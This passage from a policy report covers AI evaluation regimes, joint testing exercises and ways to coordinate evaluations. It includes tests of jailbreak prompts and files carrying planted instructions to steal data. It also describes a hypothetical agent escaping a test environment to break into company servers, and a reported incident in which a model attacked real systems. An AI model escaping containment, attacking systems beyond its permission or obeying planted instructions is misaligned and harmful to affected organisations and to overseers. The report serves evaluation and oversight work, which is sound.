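| Test results and transcripts | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary | Background for the auditor | Yes |
| Outside evaluator's report | Usually required | Optional, but the developer must disclose outsiders' role | Background for the auditor | Mostly |
| Argument that the risk is acceptable | Required in detail | Partly covered by the summary | Background for the auditor | Partly |
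| Records of following its own safety framework | Regular self-assessment | Useful if the state investigates | Probably central to the audit | The records, but not the conclusion |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Part of the wider risk assessment | Sent regularly to a state agency | Background for the auditor | Partly |

Suppose an agent escapes a test environment and breaks into the servers of a company in Lyon, without hurting anyone. The Code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. In California, the same break-in might not be reportable. The developer could use the same timeline of events and technical analysis everywhere, but its lawyers would have to decide separately for each place whether and by when it must report.

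### Problems that every regulator shares

Legislators have to write rules for a science that keeps changing. If a law passed in 2025 had required developers to report scores on SWE-bench Verified, it would now require a test that OpenAI considers useless for measuring coding ability. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods instead of naming particular benchmarks. That wording will stay relevant for longer, but it is harder to enforce because a developer and the AI Office can disagree about what the state of the art is.

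There is no agreed qualification for evaluators either. The Code suggests that evaluation teams include people with a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, three years of relevant work, or a published testing method that has passed peer review or is widely used. Outside evaluators must also have suitable security and protect commercial secrets. Meeting these criteria doesn't show that a team can run a particular test well, because a virologist with a doctorate, for example, may have no experience getting a language model to show what it can do.

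There are also too few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) found that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards made their work inconsistent. Under the Code, a shortage of qualified evaluators can excuse a developer from outside testing. That is fair to a company that has searched honestly, but it weakens the requirement most in areas with the fewest experts.

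Confidentiality makes it hard to pass results between countries. CAISI can test a model against scenarios that draw on classified knowledge, but it may be unable to show those scenarios to the AI Office. An outside evaluator may have promised a developer not to share its report with anyone else. The AI Office must also protect the trade secrets it receives. Each regulator could therefore know something important about a model that the others don't.

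These arrangements also don't oblige any government to accept another country's test results, as mutual recognition would. If three regulators each ran their own 20-business-day test, one after another, the developer would wait 60 business days, or about 12 weeks. Running the tests at the same time would cut the wait to 20 business days but require three qualified teams. There are small steps towards recognition. The Code's signatories may be able to rely on international standards for some of its provisions, and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

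If governments fully recognised each other's tests, a fault in one test could mislead several of them, just as Irregular's faulty test scenario affected several developers. Separate tests of GPT-5.5's hacking skills were also useful because their results differed. As a reasonable compromise, regulators could accept each other's transcripts and descriptions of the set-up but draw their own conclusions. They could then spend their limited testing time on whatever the first test left out.

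### Binding or voluntary duties?

Supporters of binding duties can point out that much currently depends on a developer's cooperation. A company can refuse a government early access, give evaluators a week instead of four, or ignore an adverse finding. A company that voluntarily delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a legal minimum applies to both.

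The powers also matter only if the Commission uses them. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of European enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the publicly known measures were mostly requests for information. Investigations normally start this way, but it is still unclear whether the Commission would ever keep a popular model off the market.

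The case for voluntary arrangements is partly that the science of evaluation is still immature. If lawmakers require a particular method too early, developers will optimise for it and evaluators will have less reason to improve it. Voluntary agreements are also quick to change, and companies may speak more openly to an institute that can't fine them. California's use of OpenAI's own incident count strengthens this argument.

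A badly designed binding requirement can also achieve very little. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI tools used in hiring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. It warns that poorly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public.

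The unsettled science of evaluation is a strong objection to rules that prescribe a particular test, but a much weaker one to rules about access, time and disclosure. It doesn't prevent anyone from checking whether an outside team had 20 business days with the model, whether the team received a version without refusals, or whether the developer replied to its findings. Legislators could require these things now and leave the choice of tests to guidance that experts can revise every few months.

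## How have organisations coordinated their testing, and what has it achieved?

Governments don't have to accept each other's test results, so coordination between testers depends mostly on goodwill. The broadest attempt is the Network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China isn't a member, though its developers produce many of the leading open-weight models.

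The members adopted the current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the group would focus on the science of measurement and that Britain would coordinate it. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names.

The members want different things from the Network. The British announcement stresses that public trust is vital to AI adoption. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The focus on measurement probably makes cooperation easier, because governments can agree on how to calculate a margin of error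 without agreeing on which risks matter most. But it also means the Network offers little guidance on what to do after a bad result.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The Network ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In the second, in early 2025, the institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether an AI model can grade the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

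The institutes chose two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They translated 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking into up to nine other languages, including French and Telugu. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, which native speakers checked. Singapore's institute ran the main tests. A third AI model and people at the institutes who knew the language then judged whether each answer was acceptable. When they disagreed, the institutes used the human judgement.

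On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes didn't reveal which model was which. In most other languages, the models did slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers to jailbreaking prompts only about half the time.

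The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the AI grader accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted this because of the warning, but the human grader thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

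These disagreements are a serious problem for anyone who wants to test safeguards cheaply. In Japanese, the AI grader's rate of disagreement with people was larger than the gap between English and other languages that the institutes were trying to measure. An evaluator who relied on the grader alone could easily have missed the gap or reported one that didn't exist.

Even an accurate translation may not test the same thing as the original. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. It found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* described something legal in Canada, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

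### Testing agents

The Network published the results of its third exercise in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers its two strands. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. The United States isn't listed as a participant in this exercise or the multilingual one, although the hacking strand used CAISI's version of a benchmark.

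To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote some new ones about fraud. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent had to refuse to pass the test. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to steal data, which the agent had to ignore. In a third group, the request was harmless but vague, such as emailing a contact who shared a name with someone else, and the agent had to handle it safely, for example by asking which contact the user meant.

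Averaged across the languages, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other passed 23%. These figures are much lower than in the multilingual exercise, but they don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools for a vague one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. A more skilful agent could therefore score higher without being more careful, and might do more damage when it agreed to a harmful request.

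The better agent's scores ranged from about 33% in its worst language to 57% in its best. With 156 tasks, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the agent had been equally safe in all nine languages and the scores had varied independently, chance alone would have produced an average gap of about 12 points between the best and worst. The actual gap was twice that, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it, but the ranking of the languages in between means little.

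This time, the institutes used two AI graders, which disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of the tasks and were usually more lenient. Both classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that AI graders can give a rough indication but can't yet reliably replace people in judging what an agent did.

### What affected the hacking results

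In the hacking strand, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. All three started with the same basic set-up, then varied the instructions, the tools, the token limit and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. A higher temperature made one model worse and hardly affected the other. The full report by Seah and colleagues says Model E got worse, while UK AISI's summary says Model F did. The full report is probably right, because it includes the detailed analysis.

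Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. On Cybench, one model reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it made little progress with the higher limit either. The participants recommended checking where extra tokens stop helping before setting a limit, and warned that stronger models might behave differently. UK AISI's 2026 tests on The Last Ones confirmed this warning. Some models were still improving at 100 million tokens, so an evaluator using the joint exercise's limit would have badly underestimated them.

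The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Institutes that use the same faulty environment can get results that agree closely but are all too low. The participants noticed the faults by reading the transcripts.

### Where the results differed, and why

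The exercises give only limited evidence about whether two institutes testing the same model would get the same result. In the language work, Singapore's institute ran most of the tests, and the others mainly translated and graded. Most of the reported differences are therefore between languages, models, graders or settings.

| Difference | Likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The two models' scores in Kiswahili were up to 31 points apart in the multilingual test | The model | Both received the same prompts |
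| Models gave acceptable answers in one language but not in English, or the reverse | The model, the translation or chance | Over 80% of mismatches came from real differences in the answers |
| Some agents' tools failed in other languages | The translation | A name might appear in translation in the task but not in the tool |
| People and AI graders reached different verdicts | The grading method | Both judged the same answers |
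| Hacking success was much lower on Cybench than on Intercode | The choice of benchmark | The models and basic settings were the same |
| In South Korea's extra tests, one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version | Unclear | The AI graders may have made mistakes |

Vij and colleagues find the 80% figure encouraging because it suggests that inconsistent human grading wasn't the main problem, but it doesn't show that the safeguards themselves were weaker. A model may answer differently because the translated prompt is clumsy or because its answers vary between attempts. The institutes reported one run per language, although checks in a few languages found the results reasonably consistent.

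The institutes learned from one exercise to the next. In the agent test, they added a second AI grader, recorded more detail about each answer and kept the AI verdicts separate from the human graders' main worksheet. They had also recommended repeating every test several times, but the results for fraud and leaks again came from a single run.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026, the Network published eight areas of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. In short, evaluators should:

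1. Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
2. Explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the set-up to the purpose, which may be to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. Check the quality of both the design and the results, even when resources are limited.
5. Describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities.
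6. Make the main findings understandable to people who aren't specialists.
7. Estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use, so that the results are more likely to hold elsewhere.
8. Consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

Few people who test AI would object to any of these, and two evaluators could follow all eight and still run tests that nobody can compare. But the list does set a standard that many published evaluations don't meet. For example, most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed didn't use uncertainty estimates to compare models.

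At the same time, the Network published five questions that its members and industry hadn't settled: whether evaluations should use risk models, what to prioritise with limited resources, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems. Canada, France and Singapore have since published their own answers to some of these questions, but those are the views of individual institutes.

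### A guide to the simplest tests

The Network's best-practice guide followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and earlier sections cover much of its detailed advice, such as the procedure for tuning a test. The guide also usefully distinguishes between how evaluators obtain answers and how they score them. The Network says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that the instructions may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another.

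The guide also calls preregistration best practice, meaning that evaluators document and agree on their experiments, and draft the form of their report, before testing the model. Preregistration would make it harder to choose a benchmark or comparison after seeing which gives the more convenient result.

However, the guide leaves out most of the difficult work. It doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, nor does it cover red-teaming, agent tests, uplift studies, tests of a model's tendencies or assessments by subject experts. It would exclude most of the outside work on GPT-5.5 that earlier sections discuss, including UK AISI's jailbreak, its practice networks and Apollo's deception tests.

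This is still a sensible place to start, since new evaluators are likely to begin with automated tests. UK AISI says the members plan to work on agents next. It is too early to say whether evaluators follow the guide or get better results when they do.

### The American draft behind the guide

The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft on 30 January 2026. The draft is voluntary guidance for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI. NIST asked for comments by 31 March. It was still a draft in June, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

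The two documents overlap but complement each other. The American draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide covers choosing and running benchmarks for outside evaluators, with more on elicitation, and often refers readers to the draft for detail. If NIST changes the draft substantially, the Network will have to revise its guide, or the guide will refer evaluators to outdated advice.

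NIST released the draft two weeks before the Network published its areas of consensus, and says the consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. A detailed text from one member probably helped ten governments agree more quickly, but it also gives that member a lot of influence over what the others treat as normal practice. NIST says CAISI will continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. However, the draft also draws on British and Singaporean documents, and refers readers to the validity requirements in the European Code.

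### Coordination between companies

Developers coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes reports on its members' practices. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three things an outside assessor can do for a developer. Assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, such as a biologist's knowledge of what makes a laboratory procedure fail.

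The Forum says repeating a test often reveals mistakes in the original software, or shows that a small change in the prompt changes the result. But to repeat a test exactly, the assessor needs nearly the same version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, which developers may consider too sensitive to share.

The Forum calls for shared frameworks and benchmarks, which would make outside assessors' results easier to compare. But it also values assessors who use different methods, because a finding has stronger support when different tests agree than when the same test is repeated. The report describes what member companies do or have considered, and sets no minimum for how often they must use outside assessors or how much access they must give them.

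When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own safety tests rather than simply checking the other's calculations, so this was coordination of the second kind. A rival has the skill to find weaknesses and isn't inclined to excuse them. But it may also have a commercial interest in the result, and if both companies overlook the same risk, exchanging models won't reveal it. The models were also already public, so the tests couldn't inform the decision to release them.

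### Britain and the United States

UK AISI and CAISI have worked together on particular models as well as on methods. Their new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed how badly tests that used older attacks could underestimate the risk of hijacking. In July 2026, a week after Kimi K3's release, they published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. They also worked with METR, RAND and others on the seven-step procedure for analysing transcripts.

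This partnership has produced more timely evidence about new models than the Network's exercises, whose main purpose was to improve methods. Two institutes can presumably agree on a test much faster than ten, and these two already had experienced technical teams. But they don't always coordinate. For example, they used different exercises to test GPT-5.5's hacking skills.

### Shared software

Much of the practical coordination happens through shared software. UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot send tasks to models, handle errors, record the results and include many public benchmarks, so evaluators don't have to write this code from scratch. The Network says this reduces mistakes and makes it easier for others to repeat or extend a test.

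The joint exercises depended on shared testing tools. Singapore's institute ran the language tests in Moonshot and published the multilingual prompts and scoring methods there for anyone to use. In the hacking strand, participants used Inspect's standard format for messages and tool calls, so transcripts from different institutes had the same structure. This let the institutes divide the analysis between them.

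Shared software doesn't by itself make results comparable. Two teams can run the same benchmark in Inspect with different token limits and get very different scores. An error in the software can also affect everyone who uses it. Inspect's source code is open, so outsiders can look for such errors, but they have to know that something is wrong. Occasionally rerunning a benchmark in unrelated software would be a good check, particularly for results that influence a release.

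### Common methods or variety?

The main argument for standard tests is that they let people compare results. For example, if the four organisations that disagreed about GPT-5.5's hacking skills had run some of the same tasks, they might have found out why they disagreed. Standards also help new evaluators avoid known mistakes.

The main argument for using different tests is that any test may have faults. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of containing a fault that hides a dangerous skill. If three evaluators run the same test, there is a 20% chance that all three miss the skill. If each builds its own test and the faults are independent, the chance falls to 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. The real benefit is smaller, because evaluators read the same research and borrow from the same benchmarks. Even so, when three evaluators get the same result from the same test, people can become much more confident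 in it than they should be.

Developers can also train models to do well on standard tests, and governments may keep using these tests after they stop being informative. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they score higher on those tests than their general ability would justify.

Besides its draft on standard benchmarks, NIST released another draft in August 2026 to help organisations design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's aims instead of relying on generic tests. A hospital and a bank could follow the same method and end up with different tests. Their results wouldn't be comparable, but each test would be more useful for the decision that organisation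 had to make.

A reasonable compromise is to standardise some parts of testing and leave others open. Common rules for reporting budgets, safeguards and uncertainty would barely reduce the variety of tests, because evaluators could still design whatever tests they like. A small set of shared tasks would also make different tests easier to compare. Exam boards do this by including some of the same questions in different exams, and CAISI's statistical method could allow similar comparisons for AI, provided that the shared tasks measure the same skill as the others. Evaluators could then spend most of their time on their own tests.

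### Four ways to coordinate

The options differ in what they share: the method, the questions, the work or the judgement of who is competent.

| Option | Main benefit | Main weakness | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Others can repeat and compare results | They go out of date, and one mistake spreads to everyone | The Network's guide and NIST's draft |
| Shared private test sets | Evaluators can compare models that haven't seen the questions | Outsiders can't check the questions | A few early programmes |
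| Division of labour | Scarce experts cover more risks | Nobody may check the specialist, and some risks may have no specialist | Joint exercises and informal specialisation |
| Accreditation | Buyers and regulators can identify competent evaluators | A good evaluator can still run a bad test | Standards at an early stage |

Private test sets are the best protection against models being trained on known questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its 600 chemistry questions concern knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered a question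 even when they identified a possible harmful use.

Someone still has to check such a test for faulty questions without making it public. Several institutes could each send an expert to inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. They would also need to control where the test runs, because developers may be able to record the questions if their models run on their own computers. NIST's new testing programme, AITE, also keeps its test data private, but NIST says the programme's first three tasks involve analysing images, so it doesn't yet cover dangerous skills such as hacking.

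Dividing the work makes sense because few organisations have both biologists and hacking experts. It worked well in the language exercises, where institutes contributed speakers of Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi whom Singapore might have struggled to find alone. When testing for dangerous skills, a second team should probably repeat at least part of the specialist's work, since otherwise everyone else would rely on results that include any mistakes the specialist made.

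Accreditation will probably have to wait, because an accrediting body needs agreed standards to judge evaluators against, and so far the Network has them only for the simplest tests. If accreditation began before those standards existed, it might reward paperwork and academic credentials more than skill at testing models. Accreditation could already cover some basics, though, such as how evaluators protect confidential data and handle conflicts of interest.

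Variety is much less useful for containing dangerous tests. One careless evaluator can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, and a common minimum standard still lets anyone take further precautions. The Network's guide gives only brief advice on isolating models. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They want the most advanced models to start out physically disconnected from outside networks.

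Such a register could have helped in July, when Anthropic learned that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and, a day later, the model began doing the same in tests at UK AISI. To be useful, the register would have to alert other testers within hours, before anyone had finished investigating. The scientists want governments to create the body because they don't think voluntary commitments are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Commission says it won't apply the Act's rules to a test until the model has escaped.
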